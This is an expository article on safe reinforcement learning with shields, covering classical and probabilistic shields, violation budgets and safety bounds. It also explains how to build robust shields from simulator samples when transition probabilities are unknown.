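# Safe reinforcement learning with shields when the transition probabilities are unknown and only a simulator is available

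## What a shield does, and what it needs to know

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes the resulting state and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. A shield limits the agent's choices at each step so that a safety requirement holds during and after training. Computer scientists first designed shields for reactive systems, which are hardware and software that must keep responding to inputs, and brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017.

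A reinforcement learning agent learns what an action does by trying it, but some actions are unsafe to try. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes three remedies: designers can shape the reward so that unsafe actions score badly, add a second cost function as a constraint, or block unsafe actions outright. Blocking can come with a proof of safety, whereas a penalty teaches the agent only after it has made the mistake, and even a trained agent may still choose unsafe actions.

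A shield is usually built from an accurate description of the environment. This is in tension with the central aim of reinforcement learning, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning good behaviour from noisy samples without such a description.

### Rewards, policies and the accident limit

The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function R and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a grid, where each cell is a state. If the drone flies north from a particular cell, P gives the probability that it arrives in the cell to the north and the probability that the wind pushes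 it diagonally into a building.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history so far and returns a probability distribution over actions, such as north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. The agent may need the more general form because reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t for some γ below 1, whereas an accident counts in full whenever it happens. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with this mismatch, there may be no optimal memoryless policy.

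The designer's problem is then to find the policy π that

maximises E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ) ], subject to Pr(accident under π) ≤ p.

The number p is the accident limit, the highest probability the designer accepts of violating the safety requirement at any point in the run. A policy with a small risk at each step can still be too dangerous over the whole run. For example, an agent with an independent 1% chance of an accident at every step has about a 63% chance of at least one accident in a hundred steps.

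A shield often can't eliminate risk, because sensors fail and other aircraft behave unpredictably. Allowing a little risk can also help the agent learn faster and collect more reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a longer route and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk on any one action, looking 20 steps ahead, let it fly between the buildings. With either of these shields, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

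### From a safety rule to a set of bad states

The rule "never hit a building" rules out certain states directly. Other rules involve time, such as a requirement that a valve stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Whether closing the valve now breaks that rule depends on when it was opened, which can't be determined from the current water level.

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, designers usually write such a rule in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The rule is a safety rule if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. A finite history that makes a violation certain, whatever happens next, is called a bad prefix. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because however long the drone has flown without arriving, it could still arrive later.

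For any safety rule there is a finite automaton that detects the bad prefixes. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads what happens at each step and moves from one internal state to another. It enters a failure state when a bad prefix is complete. For the valve, the automaton counts the seconds since the last switch. The designer combines the MDP and the automaton into a product whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the MDP and q is a state of the automaton. The agent breaks the rule exactly when the product reaches a pair whose q is a failure state. This turns a rule about time into a set of bad states to avoid, and from here on "accident" means reaching one of them.

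The pairing multiplies the number of states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15-by-15 grid with bombs and medics. An agent that steps on a bomb must, within ten steps, reach a medic cell and be on one at the following step too. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the 225 cells become 4,950 product states.

A safety abstraction, by contrast, is a smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety. The same authors use a Pacman game in which the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost. The map has 28 free cells, so each arrangement of Pacman and ghost can occur with up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) patterns of remaining coins. The coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the abstraction can leave them out, which reduces the model to 4,624 states.

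An abstraction may merge two states if they agree on which actions are available and on every fact the safety rule mentions, and if each action leads from both of them to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the ghost sped up as the coins ran out, the number of coins would affect safety, and a shield that ignored it would use a false model. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that finding a suitable abstraction can take considerable expertise.

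### The classical shield

Suppose first that the limit is zero, so that the agent must never break the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for this case without using probabilities. They start from a coarse model of what the environment might do next and treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The opponent may choose any outcome that the model permits, the agent replies with an action, and the agent loses if play enters a bad state. An algorithm works backwards from the bad states and marks every state from which the opponent can force a loss. The unmarked states form the winning region. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie inside that region.

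Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield computed from it prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank is back at 4 litres. The calculation doesn't include how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn that.

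Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent's choice, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from, or after the choice, where it checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Later authors call these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it can confuse the learning because, when the shield replaces an action, it is unclear which of the two actions the reward should be credited to. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward received for its replacement. Under both schemes the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

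They prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, provided the coarse model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. In a test by Könighofer and colleagues, where a second drone could move in any way, an unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, while the shielded agent never collided and settled on a good policy in a fraction of the time.

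Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks every action that could later lead to a bad state with any positive probability, and so may block most actions. A shield that allows a 2% risk but forbids a 20% one must be able to distinguish between them.

### The lowest achievable accident probability

Telling them apart takes a number for each state: the smallest accident probability that any policy could achieve from there. Call it m(s). For a bad state, m(s) = 1. For every other state,

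m(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the agent takes the action whose consequences are safest on average, assuming that it goes on acting as safely as possible. The equation can have several solutions, and m is the smallest of them.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess of 1 for the bad states and 0 for all the others, putting these numbers into the right-hand side, and using the results as the next guess, over and over. For example, imagine that a drone caught in a gust can either land at once, with a 15% chance of crashing, or hover. In each second of hovering, it crashes with probability 0.01, the wind drops and it is safe with probability 0.09, and nothing changes with probability 0.9. The first round gives hovering a risk of 0.01, the second gives 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, and the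 third gives 0.0271. The numbers climb towards the true value, 0.1, so hovering is safer than landing, which has a risk of 0.15.

The estimates approach m(s) from below, so stopping early gives a figure that is too low. After ten rounds the figure is about 0.065. A designer with a limit of 0.08 who stopped there would conclude that the drone can meet the limit, when no policy can. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore replace m(s) with a safety bound β(s), which is never lower than m(s) and exceeds it by at most a small margin. Refined versions of value iteration, such as interval iteration, compute bounds of this kind. Linear programming would find m exactly, but it is slow on large models.

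Every round of the calculation uses P. Suppose the drone really crashes with probability 0.02 per second of hovering, and the wind drops with probability 0.08. Hovering now carries a total risk of 0.2, so landing has become the safer choice, and m for this state has risen from 0.1 to 0.15. An error of one percentage point in one transition probability has changed which action is safer. A missing transition function is therefore a serious problem for probabilistic shields, and a rough guess at it may do real damage.

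Once these numbers are known, the simplest probabilistic shield is easy to build. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′), the average of m over the states the action might lead to. Their pre-shield offers the agent every action whose risk is at or below a threshold, or the least risky actions if none qualifies. Their software does most of this automatically, but users must supply the model themselves unless they use one of its ready-made grid worlds.

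Judging each action separately lets permitted risks accumulate. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, each of four steps offers a safe action and one with a 10% chance of accident, and the limit is 10%. The dangerous action passes the test every time, because the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it at all four steps has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. To keep the probability of an accident over a whole run under p, a shield needs to track how much risk the agent may still take, called a violation budget.

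### Four kinds of access

What a designer can do without P depends on what is available in its place.

When the transition probabilities are known, the designer can use them to compute the shield before the agent takes its first step.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the best substitute is a settable simulator, a program that a user can place in any state and give any action, and that returns a sampled next state. Chen and colleagues call this a generative model, and observe that it removes the need for exploration because the user can sample any state and action. Accidents in the simulator waste only computing time. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, also describes a weaker variety, the local simulator, which can be reset only to states it has already visited.

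A black-box environment runs only from its initial state, one episode at a time. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024) call this a trace model, and they call a simulator that can be set to a chosen state a reset model. They give evidence that some learning problems that are solvable with resets become hard without them. This is a problem for shielding because the only way to get information about dangerous states in a black-box environment is to visit them. The term "simulation access" can also refer to a black box. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the simulation runs from the initial state. However, they assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities.

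The last case is a fixed dataset, a log of past behaviour that cannot be extended. Chen and colleagues describe two common difficulties with such data. The log may cover only part of what can happen, and it reflects the policy that produced it, which may differ a good deal from the one the agent should learn.

One way to build a shield is to collect data first, estimate P, and compute the shield from the estimate. Brorholt and colleagues reject this approach as hardly applicable in the real world, because nothing protects the agent while it gathers the data. Their objection is decisive when the black box is also the real machine, but it has little force when the data come from a settable simulator, although the designer then has to trust that the simulator behaves like the real system.

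There are three main competing approaches to shielding without a known model. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues sample the simulator first, then build a shield that accounts for every model that is plausible given the samples, a set they represent as a robust MDP. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. *ProSh* (2025) uses a critic instead of a transition table. The critic is a learned function that estimates how risky an action is, so the method's guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

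### A worked example

A system with five states is enough to compare these approaches. It adds rewards to a system that Heck and colleagues use in a proof.

From the start state, the system moves to state L or state R with probability 0.5 each, whatever the agent does. In either state, the agent picks one of two actions: "careful", which always leads to a safe ending, or "risky", which always leads to an accident, the only bad state. The reward is 1 for picking "risky" in L and 0 for everything else. The accident limit p is 0.5.

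The agent may randomise, so a policy here consists of the probability of picking "risky" in L and the probability of picking it in R.

A designer who knows the model already has all of this information. A designer with a settable simulator can place the system at the start a thousand times and count the moves to L, though the count will rarely be exactly 500, and can try "risky" in both states without causing a real accident. In a black-box environment, each episode passes through only one of L and R, and the designer learns that "risky" causes an accident only when one happens. A log from operators who were always careful would contain no examples of "risky".

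## Shields that limit action distributions through a violation budget

A fixed threshold on risk fails in states where every action is dangerous. If the threshold is 5% and the safest available action carries a 10% risk, no action qualifies. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one in the same state. Their δ-shield allows an action a in state s if

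δ · risk(s, a) ≤ m(s).

Here risk(s, a) is the risk of action a in state s, as defined in section 1, and m(s) is the risk of the safest action in s. The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. For the drone in the gust, where hovering had a risk of 0.1 and landing 0.15, the shield allows landing as long as δ is at most two thirds.

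Under the relative rule, the shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action to take. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for this reason.

As a side effect, the relative rule tolerates more extra risk in more dangerous states. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in terms of the probability of staying safe. Suppose the best action in a state keeps the agent safe with probability 0.75, and the threshold is 0.6. A fixed threshold allows actions with a probability as low as 0.6, while a relative one allows them down to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, even though the state is already dangerous.

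In a state where the safest action has no risk, the formula becomes δ · risk(s, a) ≤ 0, and every risky action fails it unless δ is zero. All the systems that Heck and colleagues tested had a policy with zero risk, so the δ-shield blocked every risky action, as a classical shield would. They also tried a variant that compares risks by subtraction instead of division. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, this variant did not restrict a reward-seeking agent, and the accident probability stayed at 48%.

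Jansen and colleagues improved a Pacman agent's results with δ-shields. They estimated how the ghosts move by counting their moves in small mazes, then computed each action's risk over the next ten steps. In a 9-by-7 maze with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate during training from 4% to 84%. In a 27-by-25 maze with four ghosts, it raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the win rate was zero with or without the shield. A game ends only when Pacman has collected everything or a ghost has caught him, so the shielded agent was still caught in about one in six games in the small maze and practically every game in the large one. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the lookahead being too short to keep several ghosts from closing in.

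### How acceptable risks add up

A longer lookahead would not have been enough, because a δ-shield lets permitted risks accumulate, just as a fixed threshold does.

The problem is easy to calculate in a small system from Heck and colleagues, which can be pictured as a vehicle that must get through three stages. In stages 1 and 2 it can go slowly, which is safe, or fast, which causes a crash with probability 0.1. In stage 3 it has no choice and crashes with probability 0.1. The accident limit is 0.2.

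If the vehicle goes fast in stage 1 and slowly in stage 2, its accident probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the limit. Once it has reached stage 2, going fast there also has a risk of 0.19, against 0.1 for going slowly. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows going fast in both stages, since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. So does a fixed threshold of 0.2. But a vehicle that goes fast twice has an accident probability of

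0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.271.

Each action that a δ-shield allows can multiply the lowest achievable accident probability, averaged over the next states, by up to 1/δ. With δ = 0.5, this probability can double at every step until it reaches 1.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter shield, which would evaluate each action as if the agent took the most dangerous option at every later step. In the three-stage example, this shield forbids going fast in stage 1 because the vehicle might go fast again in stage 2, so it rules out the acceptable plan of going fast once and then slowing down. With a limit of 0.15, it allows no action in stage 1, because even a slow start could lead to a risk of 0.19. Yet a vehicle that goes slowly throughout has a risk of only 0.1.

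A good shield for this system would allow the vehicle to go fast in either stage but not in both. To do that, it needs a record in stage 2 of what happened in stage 1. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a shield without this memory to keep the computation manageable, even though the agent may then reach a state where no action meets the threshold.

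### A budget attached to the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall show that a shield can store one number alongside the current state instead of the whole history. They pair each state s with a violation budget y, an upper bound on the probability of an accident from that point on. The run starts with y = p. We assume for now that the transition probabilities are known.

At each step the agent picks an ordinary action a together with an auxiliary action v, which assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. If the system then moves to s′, the new budget is v(s′). Each v(s′) must be at least the safety bound β(s′), because no policy can be trusted to do better than that. In a bad state β is 1, so the budget there must also be 1.

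The agent may also randomise. Its choice is then a probability distribution ρ over pairs (a, v), and the shield allows ρ if the expected next budget is no larger than the current one:

Σ ρ(a, v) · [ Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ] ≤ y,

where the outer sum runs over the pairs (a, v) and the inner sum over the next states s′. This notation comes from Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, whose later version covers uncertain probabilities too. In the original, the agent announces one set of budgets and then a mixture of actions to go with it.

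In the three-stage example, the vehicle starts with a budget of 0.2. Suppose it goes fast. With probability 0.1 it crashes, and the crashed state needs a budget of 1. With probability 0.9 it reaches stage 2, so the condition is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v(stage 2) ≤ 0.2,

and v(stage 2) can be at most 0.111. Going fast again would cost 0.19, so the shield forbids it, while going slowly costs 0.1 and is fine. If the vehicle goes slowly in stage 1 instead, it can carry the whole 0.2 into stage 2, and there the shield lets it go fast. The same state offers different actions, depending on the budget the agent brings to it.

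A budget is a conditional probability, so it can go up as well as down. An agent might accept a small budget after one outcome in order to have a large one after another. Earlier methods also attached a number to each state, often the safety cost accumulated so far. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall point out that in their method the agent chooses its future budget, and can choose a different one for each state it might reach next. *ProSh* also uses a budget, but defines it in terms of expected discounted cost and does not need a known model.

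When p is zero, the starting budget is zero, so every state the agent might reach must also have a budget of zero. The agent can take only actions after which it can still be certain of avoiding an accident. The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues imposes almost exactly the same restriction.

### Why accidents stay within the limit

The proof shows by induction on n that, from any state s with budget y, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most y, whichever allowed choices the agent makes.

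For n = 0, an accident has happened only if s is already a bad state. In that case y is 1, so the claim holds. Otherwise the probability of an accident is 0, so the claim also holds.

Now suppose the claim is true for n steps, and consider n + 1. The agent makes an allowed choice, the system moves to some s′, and the budget becomes v(s′). By assumption, the probability of an accident in the remaining n steps is at most v(s′). Averaging over all possible first steps shows that the probability of an accident within n + 1 steps is at most the expected next budget, which the shield keeps at or below y.

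Since the bound holds for every n, it holds for the whole run, however long. At the start y = p, so the accident probability is at most p.

The argument doesn't depend on rewards or on the agent having learned anything. Even a neural network with random weights satisfies the limit if it makes only allowed choices, so the guarantee covers training as well as deployment.

The proof doesn't require the agent to estimate its own accident probability correctly. If the agent assigns a state a larger budget than necessary, it wastes part of its allowance, and if it assigns too small a budget, the shield restricts its actions to stay within that budget once it reaches the state.

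### What the safety bound has to satisfy

The induction used β only in the bad states, where it equals 1. Elsewhere β has a different job, which is to make sure that the agent never runs out of allowed choices. For this it must pass a test in every state s that is not bad:

min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s).

The left-hand side is a Bellman step, which is one round of the calculation that section 1 used to find m. The test requires that this step does not raise β anywhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall call a bound inductive if it passes the test.

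If β passes the test, the agent always has a fallback. In a state s with budget y ≥ β(s), it can take the action that achieves the minimum and assign each next state s′ a budget of exactly β(s′). The expected next budget is then at most β(s), and so at most y. Since the budget in the next state is β(s′), the agent can repeat this step there. By the induction above, an agent that follows this fallback from s has an accident with probability at most β(s). Any β that passes the test is therefore at least m.

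Even if β is a correct upper bound on the lowest achievable accident probability in every state, it can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose that state A always leads to state B, and the lowest achievable accident probability is 0.1 in both. Setting β(A) = 0.1 and β(B) = 0.12 gives a correct upper bound in each state. But an agent in A with a budget of 0.1 has to give B at least 0.12, which exceeds its budget. The agent therefore has no allowed action, although some policy would have met the budget.

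Ordinary value iteration fails the test if it is stopped early, because its estimates are still rising towards m from below and another Bellman step would raise them. For the drone in the gust, ten rounds gave an estimate of 0.065, while the true m is 0.1.

Suppose β is set to 0.065 and the drone enters the gust with a budget of 0.08. Hovering for a second uses 0.01 for the possible crash plus 0.9 (the probability that nothing changes) times the next budget, so the next budget can be at most (0.08 − 0.01) / 0.9, or about 0.078. After another second it is 0.075, and after five seconds it is 0.066. Hovering again would require a next budget of at most 0.062, which is below β, and landing would use 0.15, which is more than the drone has left. If the wind still hasn't dropped, the shield allows no action, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the drone does next. With this β, the shield accepts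 an initial budget that no policy can meet, and the error appears only during the gust.

Starting from above avoids this, because the designer can stop after any step and have a valid β. If the first guess for the gust state is 1, a Bellman step lowers it to 0.15, the risk of landing. The next steps give 0.145 and 0.1405, and the values keep falling towards 0.1. If the agent can circle among the same states forever, however, a guess of 1 can stay at 1, because those states take their values from one another. Interval iteration handles such loops and computes both a lower and an upper bound, so the designer can see how large the remaining gap is. Sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration also produce suitable bounds, and Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall report that none of the three is clearly the fastest.

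### Why the agent needs to randomise

A deterministic agent usually can't use exactly all of its budget. Suppose the vehicle in the three-stage example earns a reward of 1 each time it chooses to go fast. If it can't randomise, the best it can do within the limit of 0.2 is to go fast once. This earns a reward of 1 with an accident probability of 0.19, leaving 0.01 of the budget that it can't use.

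An agent that randomises can use the remainder. After going fast in stage 1, it arrives in stage 2 with a budget of 0.111. Going fast costs 0.19 and going slowly costs 0.1, so it can go fast with probability x if

0.19x + 0.1(1 − x) ≤ 0.111,

which allows an x of about 0.12. The accident probability over the whole run is now exactly 0.2, and the expected reward rises to about 1.11.

The shield therefore has to check the agent's action probabilities, not just the sampled action. In stage 2, "fast" is acceptable if the agent chose it with probability 12%, but not if the probability was 50%. A post-shield that receives only the sampled action can't distinguish these cases.

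Once the agent has fixed its budgets v, the condition is a single linear inequality on the action probabilities. Every distribution that satisfies it is a weighted average of distributions that also satisfy it and involve at most two actions each. A learning algorithm can therefore search among single actions and pairs, even if the agent has dozens of actions.

### How much reward the shield gives up

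A shield that made the agent stand still would also be safe, so Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove a second, three-part theorem about reward.

- For any inductive bound β, some policy is the best of all those the shield allows, and it needs to look only at the current state and budget. It doesn't need to randomise over its choices, though each choice may itself be a mixture of actions.
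- If β equals m exactly, this policy earns as much as the best safe policy for the original system, including policies that use the whole history.
- If some policy has an accident probability strictly below p, the reward of the best shielded policy approaches that optimum as β approaches m.

Every safe policy has a set of budgets under which the shield leaves it unchanged. The agent can follow the policy and give each next state a budget equal to the policy's true accident probability from that state. These budgets are never below m, because no policy can have an accident probability below m. The average of the accident probabilities after a step equals the accident probability before it, so the condition holds at every step. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield with access only to the agent's past and present choices cannot always be both safe and fully permissive, so this result requires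 the agent to announce its budgets in advance.

The condition in the third part, known as Slater's condition, provides some slack. Suppose the limit for the drone in the gust is exactly 0.1 and hovering only just meets it. If the designer's bound is even slightly too high, say 0.1001, it exceeds the limit and the designer can't build the shield. With a limit of 0.11, the same error hardly matters.

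Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues put a number on this. Let d be the largest gap between β and m in any state, and let c be the slack at the start, p − β(start), which must be positive. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the shield costs at most 2Bε, where

ε = d / (d + c).

The fraction comes from mixing two policies. The agent gives weight 1 − ε to the best safe policy, whose budgets may fall short of β by up to d, and weight ε to a cautious policy whose budgets exceed β by c. With this ε, the surplus just covers the shortfall. For B = 1, d = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.02. If c is only 0.001, ε is one half and the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

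For this result to hold with a safety abstraction, such as the Pacman model without coins, the history of abstract states must also determine the history of full states. In Pacman it does, because the movements of Pacman and the ghost determine which coins are left. If coins appeared at random, the best policy might take a risk only when a coin was nearby, and a shield without information about the coins could not verify that the risks averaged out. The safety guarantee doesn't need this condition.

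The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists within the shield, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. Because the budget is a real number, including it in the state gives even a five-state system infinitely many states, and the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall warn that this may slow learning, and their experiments, in which the shielded agent stayed within its limits, support this.

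### Solving the worked example

In the example from section 1, the system moves to L or R with equal probability. "Risky" always causes an accident but earns a reward of 1 in L, and the limit is 0.5.

The agent can be careful in both L and R, so β is 0 in both, and the budgets can be anything from 0 to 1. At the start there is only one action, so all the agent decides there is how to divide its budget. The condition is

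0.5 · v(L) + 0.5 · v(R) ≤ 0.5.

In L, an agent that picks "risky" with probability x has an accident with probability x, so x can be at most v(L). The same goes for R. Without discounting, the expected reward is at most 0.5 · v(L).

| Budgets for (L, R) | Expected next budget | Allowed? | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | yes | 0 |
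| (1, 1) | 1 | no | – |

The best choice is (1, 0), which means the agent always takes the risky action in L and is always careful in R. The reward and the accident probability are then both 0.5. No policy can get a higher reward, since the system reaches L only half the time.

Simpler shields do not produce this solution. The safest action in L has no risk, so a δ-shield with any δ above zero blocks "risky" there, and the agent gets no reward. With δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing, and an agent that chooses "risky" in both states is certain to have an accident. A fixed threshold of 0.5 also blocks "risky" in L, because its risk there is 1.

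In this solution, an agent that reaches L is certain to have an accident. The shield permits this because the accident limit applies to the risk measured from the start, where the agent has an even chance of going to R instead. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a different requirement, such as an additional limit on the risk in each state.

If the limit were 0.25, the agent would set the budgets to (0.5, 0) and choose "risky" in L half the time, for a reward of 0.25. Without randomising, it would have to be careful everywhere and earn nothing.

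Computing β and checking the agent's choices both require the transition probabilities. Suppose the designer doesn't know them, samples the start state a thousand times and sees 480 moves to L. With 0.48 as the estimate, the budgets (1, 0.038) appear to have an expected value just under 0.5, so the shield allows them. Their true expected value is 0.519, so an agent that uses them in full exceeds the limit even though it has followed the shield at every step.

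## Using simulator samples to guard against every plausible model

In the worked example, estimating a true probability of 0.5 as 0.48 made the shield unsound, meaning that it permits some policies that exceed the accident limit. An estimate of 0.52 would have done the same with L and R swapped. If the designer treats the estimate as the truth, the shield is sound only when exactly 500 of the 1,000 draws lead to L, which happens about 2.5% of the time. More draws reduce the amount by which permitted policies exceed the limit, but they make an exact match even less likely.

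*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court et al.) replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval of plausible values. If the true model lies within these intervals, a shield that is safe for every model they allow is also safe for the true one, so the designer doesn't need to identify it.

### From draws to intervals

The designer places the simulator in a state s, applies an action a, records the next state, and repeats this n times for every state-action pair. If a safety abstraction is available, such as Pacman without the coins, the designer can sample that instead. The automaton for the safety rule needs no sampling because its transitions are already known. The grid with bombs and medics has 4,950 product states, but only 225 cells with five actions each, so there are 1,125 pairs to sample. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw up to 20,000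 samples per pair in their tests, or up to 22.5 million simulator calls for this grid.

Suppose k of the n draws led to a particular next state. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the values of the true probability that are reasonably compatible with this count. Its lower end is the probability at which k or more such draws would occur with a chance of only τ/2, and its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would occur with a chance of τ/2. The formulas are

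lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1),

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k).

Here Beta⁻¹(x; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability x, and most statistical software can compute it. If k is 0, the lower end is 0, and if k equals n, the upper end is 1. Whatever the true probability is, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − τ.

With τ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.398 to 0.602 if 50 of 100 draws move to L, and from 0.490 to 0.510 if 5,000 of 10,000 do. A hundred times as many draws make the interval about a tenth as wide.

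Many earlier tools used Hoeffding's inequality, which adds and subtracts the same margin, √(ln(2/τ) / 2n), however often the outcome occurred in the n samples. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that Clopper-Pearson needs fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality, especially when the true probability is near 0 or 1. This suits shielding, because accidents are usually rare. After one accident in 100 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 14.6%, and Clopper-Pearson gives 5.4%. Statisticians often call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact", but Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that it is still somewhat cautious, because for many true probabilities it is correct more often than the stated confidence requires.

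### Dividing the permitted error

A single interval misses the truth with a probability of at most τ, but a model with thousands of transitions has thousands of chances for a miss. The union bound limits the total: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With ψ transitions, all the intervals are therefore correct together with a probability of at least

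1 − ψτ.

For an overall confidence of 95%, the designer sets τ to 0.05/ψ. In the bomb grid, if any cell might lead to any other, there are 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 possible transitions, so τ is about 0.0000002. The width of an interval grows only with roughly the square root of the logarithm of 1/τ, so the intervals are about 2.7 times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. Narrowing them to the ordinary width takes about seven times as many draws.

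Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce the number of intervals when the designer knows which transitions are possible. An action with one possible outcome needs no interval, because the probability is 1. An action with two possible outcomes needs only one interval, because the probabilities add up to 1. With three outcomes, deriving the third probability from the other two gives a worse result, because the errors in those two estimates add up. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also divides the permitted error only over transitions whose outcome is uncertain.

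Some other ways to reduce sampling are less useful for shields. If one action in a state is certainly safe, the designer can find the state's lowest achievable accident probability without sampling the other actions. But one of those actions may give the agent more reward. Without data on it, the designer has to assume that it always leads to the worst of its possible outcomes. The shield stays safe under this assumption, but it may block an acceptably safe action.

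### Transitions that never appear in the samples

If a transition never occurs in 100 draws, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0 to 3.6%. The upper end falls to about 0.04% after 10,000 draws but never reaches zero, however many draws are taken.

This matters when a run can go on forever. In the worked example, the system stays in the safe ending once it gets there, but the samples alone can't rule out a tiny probability, at every step, of moving from there to the accident. Over an endless run, any such constant probability makes an accident certain. The worst plausible accident probability is therefore 1 in every state, and the designer can't build a shield for any limit below 1, however many samples are available. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that, in general,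 finite samples without further information cannot support a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, one that holds with a stated confidence, about an unlimited run.

The obstacle disappears if the designer knows the graph, meaning which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities. For example, if the designer knows that a drone can only move to a neighbouring cell, all other transitions have a probability of exactly zero.

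Alternatively, the designer may know a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower ends of the intervals for all sampled next states. Once this sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another next state. Suppose p_min is 0.01 and each interval has 95% confidence. If every draw leads to the same next state, 368 draws are enough. If the draws split evenly between two next states, nearly 39,000 are needed, because both intervals have to be very narrow.

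Missing transitions can be tested for with fewer samples. A next state with a probability of 0.01 has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of never appearing in 1,000 draws. The designer can reserve a small part of the permitted error for missed transitions and then treat the graph as known. Kueffner and colleagues suggest working in this order.

With either test, p_min remains an assumption that sampling cannot confirm. If a sensor fails once in a million steps and the designer has assumed a p_min of 0.001, the learned graph will probably leave the failure out, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

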